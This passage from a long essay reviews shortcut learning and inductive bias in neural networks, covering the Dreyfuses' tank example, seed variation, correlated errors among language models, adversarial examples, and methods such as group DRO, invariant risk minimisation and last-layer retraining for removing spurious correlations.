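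McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on pairs of sentences with subject and object swapped. If the doctor visited the lawyer, it does not follow that the lawyer visited the doctor. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66%, where guessing would give 50%. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), the copies fall into two groups, one that used the grammar of the sentences and one that nearly ignored word order. No other experiment comes closer to showing networks that reach the same test score with two different definitions of "type".

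However, the copies differed widely in only one of the six main categories of this extra test and were reasonably consistent in the other five. In the category where they differed, the second sentence used only words from the first but did not follow from it. Training had led all the copies to answer most questions in the same way, with a few left to chance.

A newer experiment with speech recognition found a similar pattern. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, trained a speech model six times on 460 hours of recordings, changing only the random seed. On held-out recordings from the same source as the training data, the six word error rates (roughly, the number of mistakes per hundred words) were within 0.04 points of one another. On Common Voice, a different collection, they were up to 8.57 points apart, and the run that did best on the first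 test did worst. In another collection, the error rates for Black speakers, the group with the most errors, differed by 4.68 points between runs. Larger and more varied training data reduced the effect of the seed but did not remove it.

These results support the Dreyfuses' warning that a good test score does not show how a network will treat new kinds of cases. They are also evidence that the data are not the only cause of shortcuts. If they were, all the copies would use a shortcut to about the same degree. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of BERT, starting from five separate pretraining runs, to score how similar two sentences were. All the versions did about equally well, but they differed greatly in how strongly they associated professions with men or women. The correlation between these associations and the real share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

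But "differing completely" overstates what happened. The BERT copies all had the same pretraining, so their differences also show that a common starting point does not ensure agreement.

### Networks that make the same mistakes

Later evidence on language models points the other way. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random among the wrong options. On another set, with up to ten options, the figures were 42% and about 13%. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

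Random choice is a low baseline here. Writers of multiple-choice questions usually try to make at least one wrong option tempting, so people who answer incorrectly would also tend to choose the same one. If the answer key is wrong, good models that all answer correctly will seem to share an error. Neither point explains why a network that generalises in its own arbitrary way would choose the same options as other networks.

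*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found an even stronger overlap. On questions that models got wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, less than the best single model, which got 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, so the models had different strengths, but the majority often chose the same wrong answer. The Dreyfuses worried that networks would disagree arbitrarily, but these models may agree too much for one to be a useful check on another.

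Model size also seems to matter. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) measured how far apart the predictions for the next piece of text were among models that differed only in their random seeds. The predictions agreed early in training, then moved apart. They later grew closer again among the larger models, but not among the smaller ones.

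Some researchers think that capable networks are all approaching the same model of the world, an idea known as the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They compare how networks arrange items internally, for example whether two networks both place pictures of cats near pictures of dogs. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger et al., 2026) found that the usual measures exaggerate how similar larger networks are. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) summarises these results as showing that larger networks are increasingly alike in which items they place nearest to each other, but much less alike in the distances between items.

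Agreement about nearest neighbours is close to what the Dreyfuses meant by a shared sense of type. But this agreement is among networks, which may share it because they have similar designs and learned from similar data. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) takes this view of language models. By one measure of overall similarity, untrained models scored 0.864 and trained ones 0.612. Much of the resemblance was therefore present before training. Gröger and colleagues found this measure unreliable, so the exact numbers may not mean much.

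### Rules before experience, and the exception for chess

Dreyfus and Dreyfus proposed a remedy based on how human experts learn, which is from rules as well as experience. A chess beginner first learns explicit rules, such as how to count the value of the pieces or control the centre of the board. With practice the player sees whole situations, such as a weakness on the king's side, and eventually the right move simply comes to mind. In the Dreyfuses' view, experts no longer use the rules, but the rules have shaped how their brains changed with experience, so students who begin with the same rules end up with similar judgement.

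They suggested that a network should likewise begin with a conceptual understanding of its subject and only then learn from many cases. They admitted that nobody knew how to do this. They were not optimistic about general artificial intelligence in the twenty-first century, but saw no theoretical reason why networks could not succeed in isolated domains such as chess, where human needs and social behaviour matter little.

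The Dreyfuses were right about chess, but DeepMind's AlphaZero, the network that proved it, did not use their remedy. It learned by playing against itself, without human games or rules of thumb, and beat both the best human players and the previous generation of chess programs. The version that McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues studied in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) trained for a million steps of 4,096 positions each, about four billion positions counting repeats. The Dreyfuses had been thinking of tens of thousands of cases.

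McGrath and colleagues also looked for human chess concepts inside the network. For each concept, such as whether the player can capture the opponent's queen, they fitted a simple formula to predict it from the network's internal values. Many concepts were hard to predict at the start of training and became much easier after about 32,000 steps. This shows that the internal values contain the information, but not that the network uses it. The match with human ideas was incomplete. As AlphaZero became stronger, its internal values at first corresponded more closely to a conventional chess program's scores for threats, and later less closely.

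AlphaZero has no body and no chess teacher, so the concepts it has in common with human players can be explained by the game but not by a shared background. A queen, for example, is worth more than a pawn to anybody who wants to win. The rules also determine who has won, so further play can expose a network's wrong generalisations. The tank network could not be corrected this way, because its collection of photographs contained no tanks under cloud.

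### Whether human text is a shared background

Language models are a harder case for the Dreyfuses because these models succeed outside isolated domains. Law involves many human needs and customs, yet the best model in the Colombian test answered nine in ten questions correctly. These models have no bodies and cannot get hurt. But people wrote most of the text the models learned from, so one could say that the models share our background through that text.

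There is a good case that a network can learn some of this background from text, which records what people notice and what they treat as alike. Writers use the word "tank" for tanks in rain, in museums and at night, so a network trained on enough of their writing has evidence that the weather doesn't matter. The Dreyfuses include socialisation on their list, and much of socialisation happens through talk. Their remedy also begins with explicit rules, which a teacher normally puts into words. It would be odd to accept that human expertise is built on words but deny that a network can get any of the background from them.

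The Dreyfuses thought the most important part of the background was skill, which people cannot fully put into words. They pointed out that when people are asked what they would do in a conversation or carpentry task described to them, their answers are unreliable and even change with the wording. A record of such answers therefore captures the skill poorly. People also tend not to write down what everybody knows, so the most widely shared assumptions may be the hardest to find in text. A model can also learn what people say about pain without having any reason of its own to avoid pain.

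The experiments only partly answer whether a network must share a human background. BERT had learned from Wikipedia and a large collection of books before McCoy and colleagues trained it further, yet some copies still did not distinguish who visited whom. Learning from human text therefore does not guarantee that a network will make distinctions any reader would make. But BERT is small and old by current standards, and later models show that text can supply enough background for a great deal of ordinary human work, without a body or human needs.

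Defenders of the Dreyfuses could reply that text is the shared background, and that the success of networks trained on it proves them right. This reply keeps only a weaker claim, that a network needs a lot of information from human life, and drops the Dreyfuses' requirements of brain-like connections, emotions and a vulnerable body. The weaker claim is plausible for tasks that depend on human customs, but nothing could prove it wrong if people counted every success as proof that the network had shared enough. To test it, one would have to say in advance which tasks text cannot prepare a network for, perhaps ones that depend on touch or balance, and then see whether networks fail at them.

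### Whether the shadow network made a mistake

The Dreyfuses wrote that when a network gives an unexpected answer, one could equally well say that it "has all along been acting on a different definition" of the type. The network in the tank story sorted the photographs consistently, and its rule worked on new pictures from the same two days. The photographs and labels alone give no reason to call the network wrong.

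But the army wanted the network to find tanks, and for that purpose it was wrong, because it would report a tank in any sunny wood and miss one under cloud. If an archivist had wanted to sort the same photographs by the day they were taken, the shadows rather than the tanks would have been the right feature. "Mistake" and "different type" can therefore both be correct descriptions of the same behaviour, because the first compares it with what somebody needs and the second only identifies the rule the network followed.

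A network can be judged faulty even if it does not share the purpose of the people who use it. A smoke alarm that stays silent in a fire is faulty, even though it has no wish to avoid burning. Someone has to know what the alarm is for, but they can build that knowledge into the device or the tests it must pass.

The Dreyfuses anticipated this reply in 1988. They argued that a network restricted to generalisations its designers consider reasonable shows only the intelligence they built into it for one context, and lacks the common sense to adapt to another. This objection is serious if the aim is a machine with general human intelligence, but it matters much less if the aim is a tank detector for an army.

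### Useful features that people cannot see

Research on adversarial examples makes it less obvious that the human sense of type is the standard and the network's is a deviation from it. An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to fool a network, often so slightly that people see no difference. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) describes a well-known case in which a network classified a picture of a panda as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence after a tiny change to the picture.

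Researchers first assumed that such networks had fitted meaningless noise in their training pictures. But an alteration designed to fool one network often fools others too, and even produces the same wrong label, which would be strange if each network had fitted its own noise. To test the assumption, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) altered pictures so that a network misclassified them, then labelled each picture with that wrong class, so that a picture of a dog might be labelled "cat". The labels would have looked like nonsense to a person, but a new network trained only on these pictures did well on unaltered photographs. The faint patterns in the alterations must therefore also occur in real pictures of cats.

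In a second experiment they removed such patterns from the training pictures. The resulting networks were harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary photographs, because they could no longer use the patterns. Buckner reports that several groups commented on this work, and that even the initially sceptical ones eventually replicated the results.

Buckner thinks the networks may be detecting something real that people miss, but that it is hasty to conclude so, because a pattern can be useful for prediction without belonging to the thing one wants to study. Such a pattern is called an artefact. A lens flare in a photograph is a good guide to where the light was coming from, but nobody standing in the scene would have seen it. Buckner also recalls a cycling route through a German forest where the flickering sunlight reliably brought on a migraine aura, a jagged shape that spreads across the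 field of vision. The aura predicted the forest perfectly even though it was not part of it.

A feature that people can't see may still be real rather than an artefact. Many birds have an extra type of colour-detecting cell in the eye, and plumage that looks dull to us may have striking contrasts for them. Those contrasts are real, and a biologist who ignored them would not understand the birds' courtship. The philosopher W. V. Quine suggested that evolution gave people their sense of similarity because it helped their ancestors survive. As Buckner notes, this is a reason to trust that sense in everyday life, but not to think that nothing else in the world is worth noticing. Other features may matter for problems our ancestors never faced, such as predicting how proteins fold.

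Buckner suggests three ways to tell real features from artefacts. One is to find out how a feature arises, as engineers did when they traced checkerboard patterns in computer-generated images to a particular step in the calculation. Another is to train many different kinds of network on the same data and see whether the feature keeps turning up. The third is to intervene, just as taking medicine for the migraine would remove the aura and leave the forest as it was.

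The second method, comparing networks, would have failed with the tanks. Networks of many different designs could all have learned to detect sunshine from the same photographs, because the fault was in the collection. Comparing networks can expose artefacts of one method, but exposing those of a collection takes different data. Intervention would have worked, because the network would still have answered "tank" if the army had driven the tank out of the sunny wood. The brightness was real, and only its link with tanks was an artefact, caused by when the photographs were taken.

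Intervention can also be too strict a test. Taking the ruler out of a photograph of a mole does not change the mole, but the ruler can still help a doctor who only wants a prediction. Someone looking for the causes of cancer should ignore it. Buckner makes the same point about lens flares, which would spoil a scientific photograph but which the director J. J. Abrams deliberately made part of the design of a *Star Trek* film.

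The clearest case of an unfamiliar but correct feature again comes from chess. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for patterns in the network's internal values that distinguished the lines of play it chose from those it rejected. They kept only patterns that were absent from human games and that another program could learn from examples. In one position where most players would continue an attack on the black king, AlphaZero moved its queen back to regroup on the other side of the board. This was the only plan that kept its advantage, although it looks like a loss of time.

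Four top grandmasters then studied examples of these concepts. Afterwards they found AlphaZero's moves more often than before, and their comments suggested that they understood the plans. The group was small, and the method had selected concepts that a learner could pick up, so AlphaZero may also rely on others that no human could. But people can use the result of the game to check whether a plan works, even if they don't share AlphaZero's sense of what is similar. A strange feature in an X-ray needs an equally independent check, such as whether it correctly predicts disease in patients at hospitals that supplied no training data.

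## The view that designers must supply the assumptions

The army knew that tanks also drive under cloud, but this was not in its photographs or labels. If a network cannot get such knowledge from its examples, its designers can build it in. On this view they should do so openly, so that others can check their assumptions. The network then does not have to share a human way of life, as long as its designer knows which differences between pictures matter for the task.

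Mitchell, who proved that a learner without any bias can only remember, drew roughly this conclusion. He wanted researchers to state their biases as explicitly as their data, and he listed five kinds that could be useful. With the tanks, they might work like this:

| Kind of bias | What it might suggest about the tanks |
|---|---|
| Facts about the subject | Tanks drive in all weathers, so ignore the sky |
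| The intended use of the rule | If a missed tank costs more than a false alarm, answer "tank" in doubtful cases |
| The source of the examples | All the pictures come from two days, so distrust anything that differs between the days |
| Simplicity and generality | Prefer the shortest rule that fits |
| Analogy with earlier rules | The weather didn't matter for lorries and ships, so it probably doesn't for tanks |

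Mitchell's example of the first kind comes from chemistry. A program that learns how molecules break apart can use the fact that certain chemical bonds rarely break, and ignore any rule that requires those bonds to break.

Only some of these would have solved the army's problem. The second kind favours the rule "a tank or sunshine". That rule may suit an army that is afraid of missing tanks, but it would still report tanks in empty woods on sunny days. A preference for simple rules does not clearly help, because "sunshine" is as short a rule as "a tank".

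In *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*, Goyal and Bengio (2020) similarly argued that larger and more varied data are important but not enough for modern networks, which need additional built-in assumptions to adapt to new conditions from only a few examples. One assumption they proposed is that when conditions change, only a few things about the world have changed.

### Knowledge in the structure of the network

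If a network layer turns the 28 × 28 = 784 pixels of an MNIST digit into 784 new numbers, and each new number depends on every pixel, the layer has 784 × 784 = 614,656 weights. A convolutional layer can also produce 784 numbers from those pixels, using a filter of 3 × 3 = 9 weights. It places the filter over each pixel, multiplies each of the nine pixels underneath by the matching weight, and adds up the results.

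The full layer could do exactly the same thing. It would set 607,932 of its weights to zero and fill the remaining 6,724 with the same nine values over and over. So the filter adds no new ability, and its advantage comes entirely from what it rules out. It assumes that the first things worth noticing, such as edges, show up in neighbouring pixels, and that a pattern means the same wherever it appears. (A first layer with 64 such filters would still have only 576 weights, though later layers need many more, because each of their filters covers the outputs of all the filters before it.)

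These assumptions suit photographs, because a tank is still a tank if it appears in the right half of a picture instead of the left. They are also why a convolutional network could not learn the position shortcut with the stars and moons. But they would not have helped the army, because a filter with nine equal weights measures brightness equally well all over the picture. To exclude such a filter, a designer could require the nine weights to add up to zero, as they do in the Laplacian that the Philco group used, which has four weights of 1, one of −4 and the rest zero.

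Other fields have other facts to build in. Ting (2025), in *Deep Learning in Astrophysics*, points out that galaxies have no right way up, yet an ordinary convolutional network has to learn each orientation separately. Astronomers therefore also use filters that work at every angle. A law of physics can enter as a penalty during training:

total error = error on the data + λ × violation of the law

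The designer chooses λ, which determines how strongly the law counts against the data.

### Knowledge in altered copies

A designer can also change the training examples instead of the network, which engineers call data augmentation. The one-weight network that used brightness to distinguish outdoor photographs from indoor ones had two training examples, an outdoor picture with x = 0.5 and an indoor one with x = −0.5. Its weight approached 2 during training.

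If the designer adds two copies of each picture, one brighter by 1 and one darker by 1, with the same label, the weight that gives the smallest error drops to about 0.55. If the copies are brighter and darker by 3, it drops to 0.08. The designer can instead replace each picture with three versions, at brightness −0.5, 0 and 0.5. Each brightness level then occurs once with each label, so the best weight is exactly 0. The designer has then supplied the assumption that brightness is irrelevant using only examples.

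Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, proves a similar result for a simplified classifier that adds up evidence from several features. The classifier gives a shortcut feature no weight if training randomises that feature in every example, but if some examples are left unaltered, the weight only shrinks. This is one reason that, as Ting says, augmentation teaches a symmetry only approximately, while an architecture can guarantee it.

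Augmentation can only stop a network from relying on features that somebody thought of and knew how to alter. In the tank story, adding darkened copies of the sunny photographs and brightened copies of the cloudy ones would have stopped a rule based on overall brightness from working, but the network could still have used shadows, which remain when a photograph of a sunny wood is darkened.

### Knowledge in the way people collect data

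Randomised collection can break links that nobody has thought of. Suppose the army photographs the wood on twenty days and brings in the tanks on ten of them, chosen at random. If ten of the twenty days turn out sunny, the chance that the tanks are there on exactly those ten is 1 in 184,756. The same calculation applies to any other condition that holds on ten of the days, such as wet ground or the use of a particular camera.

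The randomisation has to be done at the level where conditions vary. Shuffling the pictures within each day would have achieved nothing, since the weather differed between days. Twenty days is also a small sample. About one irrelevant condition in 87 would still match the tanks on at least sixteen of those days by chance, so about a dozen in a thousand would seem useful for detecting tanks.

Some labels are beyond anyone's control. A hospital can't decide at random who gets pneumonia, though it can randomly assign patients to X-ray machines. When people can produce examples to order, they can choose informative ones. In 1982 Utgoff and Mitchell suggested, in *Acquisition of Appropriate Bias for Inductive Concept Learning*, that a program faced with an ambiguity could generate the case that would resolve it and ask a trainer for the label. In the tank story, that case would be a photograph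 of a tank under a cloudy sky.

### What the methods for removing shortcuts must be told

Often the data already exist and nobody can collect them again. Researchers have developed many training methods for this situation. A standard test for these methods is Waterbirds, a set of pictures that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues made by pasting cut-out birds onto new backgrounds (*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, 2019). Most waterbirds are on water and most landbirds are on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land.

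Ordinary training minimises the average error, to which those 56 pictures contribute very little. Sagawa and colleagues instead divided the pictures into four groups, one for each combination of bird and background, and minimised the error of whichever group was worst off:

max(E₁, E₂, E₃, E₄)

where E₁ to E₄ are the average errors in the four groups. This method, known as group DRO, has to know the background of every training picture as well as the bird. It doesn't need the background once the network is in use.

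At first, group DRO often failed to help. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the task is to recognise blond hair, and the rarest group is blond men. Ordinary training and group DRO each got only 41.1% of them right on test pictures. A large network can fit every training picture, so by the end of training no group has a higher training error than another. Accuracy on the worst group rose only when Sagawa and colleagues kept the network from fitting the training pictures perfectly. It reached 86.7% when they penalised large weights and 88.3% when they stopped training early.

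A different approach looks for rules that hold across several sources of data. The standard example, from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), is a network that recognises cows on grass but misses them on beaches. If one farm photographs nearly all its cows on grass and another only most of them, grass is more strongly linked to the label "cow" in the first source than in the second, while the link between a cow's shape and the label is the same in both. The method looks for features for which the same classifier works best in every source. It requires a record of which source each picture came from, and it relies on the shortcut's link to the label varying between sources while the intended feature's link does not.

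Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found a method that needs much less computation. They trained a network on Waterbirds in the ordinary way, and it got 73.8% right in its worst group. When they showed it the birds on a plain grey background, its worst-group accuracy rose to 93.7%. The network had learned to recognise the birds, but its last layer, which combines the features into an answer, gave too much weight to the background. So they kept the rest of the network and retrained only the last layer, on a small set of images in which all four groups were equally common.

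Their comparison on Waterbirds shows what each method needs:

| Method | Information beyond the labels | Accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | none | 74.9% |
| Just Train Twice, which gives extra weight to pictures that a first network found hard | backgrounds of the validation pictures, for tuning | 86.7% |
| Group DRO | backgrounds of all training and validation pictures | 91.4% |
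| Retraining the last layer | backgrounds of the validation pictures, for tuning and retraining | 92.9% |

Engineers hold back a set of pictures, called validation pictures, for tuning the method. Kirichenko and colleagues note that virtually every method in this field uses group labels somewhere, even if only for tuning.

Retraining the last layer can only use what the rest of the network has already learned. In one of Alavi's experiments, a network trained from scratch on pictures with four strong artificial shortcuts had never learned the intended feature. Retraining its last layer raised accuracy on the worst group to only 19%, compared with about 71% when the whole network was retrained. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested the method on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and found that it could help the worst group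 but remained susceptible to shortcuts.

The information these methods require is often missing. According to *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), group labels are rarely available in practice. In its experiments, corrections were usually weaker with labels obtained using SpRAy, a tool that sorts heat maps into clusters, than with the true labels.

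### A benchmark on medical images

In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens (2026) compared methods for reducing networks' reliance on a known shortcut in three image collections. They chose the training images so that the label and an irrelevant property went together in 95% of cases, then tested the networks on images in which the link was reversed.

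The simplest remedy was rebalancing, which repeats the rare combinations during training until all are equally common. The most consistent one combined rebalancing with a change to the network. It divides the network's internal values into two parts, one for the diagnosis and one for the irrelevant property, and penalises any statistical dependence between them. The AUCs with the link reversed were:

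| Task | Irrelevant property | Ordinary training | Rebalancing | Rebalancing and separate parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 0–4 or 5–9 | thin or thick strokes | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Fluid around the lungs, from chest X-rays | patient's sex | 0.46 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Deposits under the retina, from eye scans | artificial filter | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

On the X-rays, ordinary training did no better than guessing, and rebalancing alone achieved nearly all the improvement that any method did. Combining it with separating the parts added only 0.01, far less than the variation between training runs. Separating the parts without rebalancing scored only 0.49. On the eye scans, the combination helped more, and its results also varied much less.

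After rebalancing, a simple classifier could still predict a patient's sex from the part of the network meant for the diagnosis 67% of the time, compared with 54% under the combined method. The remaining information about sex may matter if somebody later retrains the network on new data in which sex predicts the disease again.

All the methods had to be given the irrelevant property of every training image. Müller and Berens stress that controlling one known shortcut does not rule out others. Their results also depend on the 5% of training images that broke the link, because rebalancing can't add such images except by repeating existing ones.

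### When two features never come apart

If every training picture shows either a tank in sunshine or an empty wood under cloud, two cells of the two-by-two table are empty, and none of these methods can distinguish the tank rule from the weather rule. Group DRO can compare only the two groups that exist, and both rules classify those groups correctly. Looking for rules that hold across sources doesn't help either, because each feature predicts the label perfectly in every source. There are no exceptions for rebalancing to repeat, and nobody can assemble a balanced set from these pictures to retrain the last layer.

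An army that wanted to detect sunshine instead of tanks could collect the same photographs with the same labels. A method that receives only the photographs and labels must treat both armies alike, so however it is designed, it will be wrong for at least one of them.

Kirichenko and colleagues took a network pretrained on ImageNet and trained it on a version of Waterbirds in which bird and background always matched. Its accuracy was 38.4% in the worst group but 94% on grey backgrounds, so it could recognise the birds. However, its training on the matched images did not favour relying on the bird over the background. The people who made the grey pictures already knew that the bird was the part that mattered.

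Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) use two imaginary worlds in *ZIN* to show that counterexamples alone are not always enough. In both worlds, half the data come from each of two sources, and each picture has a shape and a colour that usually agree with its label.

| | First world | Second world |
|---|---|---|
| Shape agrees with the label | 75% in both sources | 80% in one source, 70% in the other |
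| Colour agrees with the label | 80% in one source, 90% in the other | 85% in both sources |
| Stable feature | shape | colour |

In the pooled data from the two sources, shape agrees with the label 75% of the time and colour 85% of the time in both worlds. Each combination of agreement and disagreement also has the same frequency in both worlds. Both features agree with the label in 63.75% of the pictures, only the shape in 11.25%, only the colour in 21.25%, and neither in 3.75%. Someone who sees only the pooled data therefore can't tell which world the data came from, however many pictures there are.

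Lin and colleagues built both worlds from coloured digits. In the test pictures, the unstable feature matched the label only 10% of the time.

| Method | Knows the sources? | Accuracy when shape is stable | Accuracy when colour is stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | no | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from failures | no | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| Environment inference | no | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

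The third method, from *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (2020), tries to infer the sources itself, starting from a network trained in the ordinary way. It does well if that network has relied on the shortcut. When colour was the stable feature, the method wrongly treated shape as stable. Its success in the first world therefore depended on the assumption that the network had relied on the shortcut, which happened to be true there.

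Lin and colleagues prove that this ambiguity is general. If the unstable features have any link with the label, another world with different stable features could produce the same pooled data. *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (2023) reaches the same conclusion for graph data, such as molecules. In its example, a shortcut predicts the label better than the intended feature in one source, worse in the other, and equally well when the sources are mixed. The paper avoids the problem by adding an assumption about which link is stronger.

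Extra information about each example can replace source labels. Lin and colleagues suggest using the time or place of a recording, which is often easy to obtain. Their method uses this information to divide the data so that unstable features vary as much as possible between the parts. The dates on the army's photographs would not have been enough, because photographs taken on the same date all had the same label.

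Knowing the sources does not guarantee success either. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) proves that the method in the last row can miss the truly stable rule even with infinitely many training sources. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* cites a careful comparison on image tasks by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, which found that neither this method nor its relatives consistently beat ordinary training on new kinds of data. The evidence for the impossibility results is therefore stronger than the evidence that the methods researchers propose in response work.

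### Removing one shortcut at a time

Most real collections contain more than one shortcut, and removing one can make a classifier worse on some pictures. Alavi explains this with a classifier that adds up votes. Suppose the bird counts for 3, the background for 4 and a watermark for 2, and a positive total gives the right answer.

| Picture | All three count | Watermark removed | Both shortcuts removed |
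|---|---|---|---|
| misleading background, helpful watermark | 3 − 4 + 2 = 1, right | 3 − 4 = −1, wrong | 3, right |
| misleading background, misleading watermark | 3 − 4 − 2 = −3, wrong | 3 − 4 = −1, wrong | 3, right |

In the first row, the watermark offset some of the harm done by the background. The picture has now lost that helpful vote, although the background's weight has not increased. The worst total still improves at each step, from −3 to −1 to 3.

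Alavi found the same pattern with real networks, on a version of Waterbirds with an added watermark. Randomising only the watermark during training raised accuracy in the worst group from 66.5% to 85.8%, but lowered it from 91.9% to 86.2% on pictures where only the background misled. Randomising the background as well raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%. Removing only some of the misleading cues is therefore worthwhile for someone who cares most about the worst case, but the overall and worst-group scores alone don't show which groups became less accurate.

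In an experiment with eight artificial shortcuts on pictures of cats and dogs, removing four of them cut accuracy by 42 percentage points on pictures where only the other four were misleading. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* warns that a network may also switch to new shortcuts. Tests for the known shortcut would not reveal this.

Designers therefore need a fairly complete list of the properties a network might use as shortcuts. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, found several distinct shortcut patterns within single image collections. They could generally reduce the gaps between groups without retraining the network, by suppressing some of its internal signals and strengthening others. But someone still has to name the suspected property, and the method also requires a second network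 trained on data balanced for it.

Alavi tried to generate the list automatically. One AI model describes the pictures that a classifier finds difficult and those it finds easy, another uses the differences to suggest possible shortcuts, and the system then edits pictures to see whether the classifier's output changes. On Waterbirds, the system correctly identified the background as a shortcut. When it could choose from a library of exact edits, accuracy on the worst group reached 93.5%, compared with 74.1% under ordinary training. When it had to make its own edits, the figure was 80%, largely because many of the edits it accepted did not change the background. Models with broad prior training suggested the shortcuts, but people had still supplied the library that made the method so effective.

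### When the built-in knowledge is wrong

A designer who adds rotated copies of handwritten digits may turn a 6 into a 9 and keep the old label. Alavi measured the effect of such mistakes by letting some edits swap the bird for one of the other class without changing the label. When only the background was randomised, a 5% rate of these bad edits lowered accuracy in the worst group from 93.4% to 63.4%. The bad edits weaken the link between the bird and the label, so the watermark, which is still in place, predicts the label better than the bird does. When both the background and the watermark were randomised, the network tolerated more bad edits.

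An architecture can also build in a wrong assumption. Convolution builds in the assumption that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. This can fail for a stellar spectrum, which records a star's brightness at each wavelength, because identical dips at different wavelengths can have different physical causes. Ting reports that convolutional networks do worse on such spectra than plain networks without that assumption. A law of physics may also fail to apply. Astronomers have trained networks to infer the Milky Way's gravity from the motions of its stars by assuming that the galaxy is in equilibrium, but real galaxies may not be in equilibrium.

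Even a correct judgement about what belongs to the task can lower accuracy. On Waterbirds, retraining the last layer lowered average accuracy from 98.1% to 94.2% when the groups were weighted as in the training data, because the background helps to classify such pictures. A designer who expects a link between background and label to persist, as with rulers beside suspicious moles in a clinic, might reasonably let the model keep using it.

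Data can sometimes expose a wrong assumption. Utgoff and Mitchell point out that if a program's examples are labelled correctly and no rule it can express fits them all, the restriction on its rules must be wrong. Their example is a program that learns when a method for integrating powers of the cosine works. The method works for odd powers, but the program had no way to express "odd". It could patch its rules by adding "5 or 7", which fits two successful examples but doesn't cover 9. Analysing why the method works leads to "odd", which covers all the cases.

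This check catches only assumptions that exclude every rule consistent with the data. If the army's designers had built in a preference for rules based on sunshine, the check would have missed it, because such a rule fitted all their photographs.

The value of built-in knowledge also depends on how much data there is. Goyal and Bengio describe such knowledge as "training data in disguise", which more real data can partly replace. They add that an imperfect assumption's flaws show most with large datasets. A learner restricted by an assumption does well on few examples because it has less to work out, but with more examples, a flexible learner can find patterns that the assumption wrongly rules out. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist, goes much further and argues against building in human knowledge at all.

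## The view that a general preference for simplicity is enough

A network with as little built in as Sutton recommends can fit almost any training data, including nonsense. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) demonstrated this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* by giving a random label to every training picture in CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. A convolutional network with about 1.65 million weights learned to reproduce all 50,000 labels, but it got only 9.78% of the held-out pictures right, about what guessing would achieve. When the same network trained on the real labels, it again got every training picture right, but it also got 85.75% of the held-out pictures right.

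Random labels did not make training much harder. The researchers kept all the settings the same, and training took at most a few times longer. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, a larger network learned 95.2% of more than a million random labels.

This was puzzling because the network generalises even though the usual guarantee is useless for a learner that can choose practically any rule. The standard ways of restraining a network don't explain why it generalises either. When Zhang and colleagues added shifted copies of the pictures and a penalty on large weights, held-out accuracy rose only from 85.75% to 89.05%.

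### A flexible set of rules with a mild preference

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, answers that a learner does not have to exclude any rules, as long as it prefers some to others. His main example is a curve with many powers of x, where wⱼ is the coefficient of xʲ. The learner minimises

total = error on the data + γw₁² + γ²w₂² + γ³w₃² + …

with γ greater than 1. If γ is 2, a coefficient of 1 costs 2 for x but 1,024 for x¹⁰. The high powers are always available, but the learner uses them only where they reduce the error by more than they cost.

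Wilson fitted a curve of this kind with powers up to x¹⁵⁰. It described both simple and complicated data reasonably well, and it could also pass exactly through pure noise. Zhang and colleagues found the same combination in neural networks, but Wilson's model can be written in one line. The fact that a model can memorise noise is therefore no reason to expect it to memorise data that contain a pattern.

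Designers can use the same idea to soften the assumptions they build into a network. For example, a designer could replace a convolutional layer with a fully connected layer and penalise departures from the convolutional pattern. Wilson reports that a method of this type, with a mild preference for rules that ignore rotation, often did as well as a network with rotational symmetry built in, and did much better where the symmetry was only approximate or absent.

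### Why simple rules might suit real problems

A preference for simple rules helps only if the right rules tend to be simple. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that they do. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string of digits. A very short program can produce a million alternating 0s and 1s, but a million coin tosses almost certainly need a program about as long as the full list. At most about one string in a million can be shortened by 21 bits or more. The no-free-lunch theorem averages over all possible labellings, and almost all of these can therefore barely be compressed.

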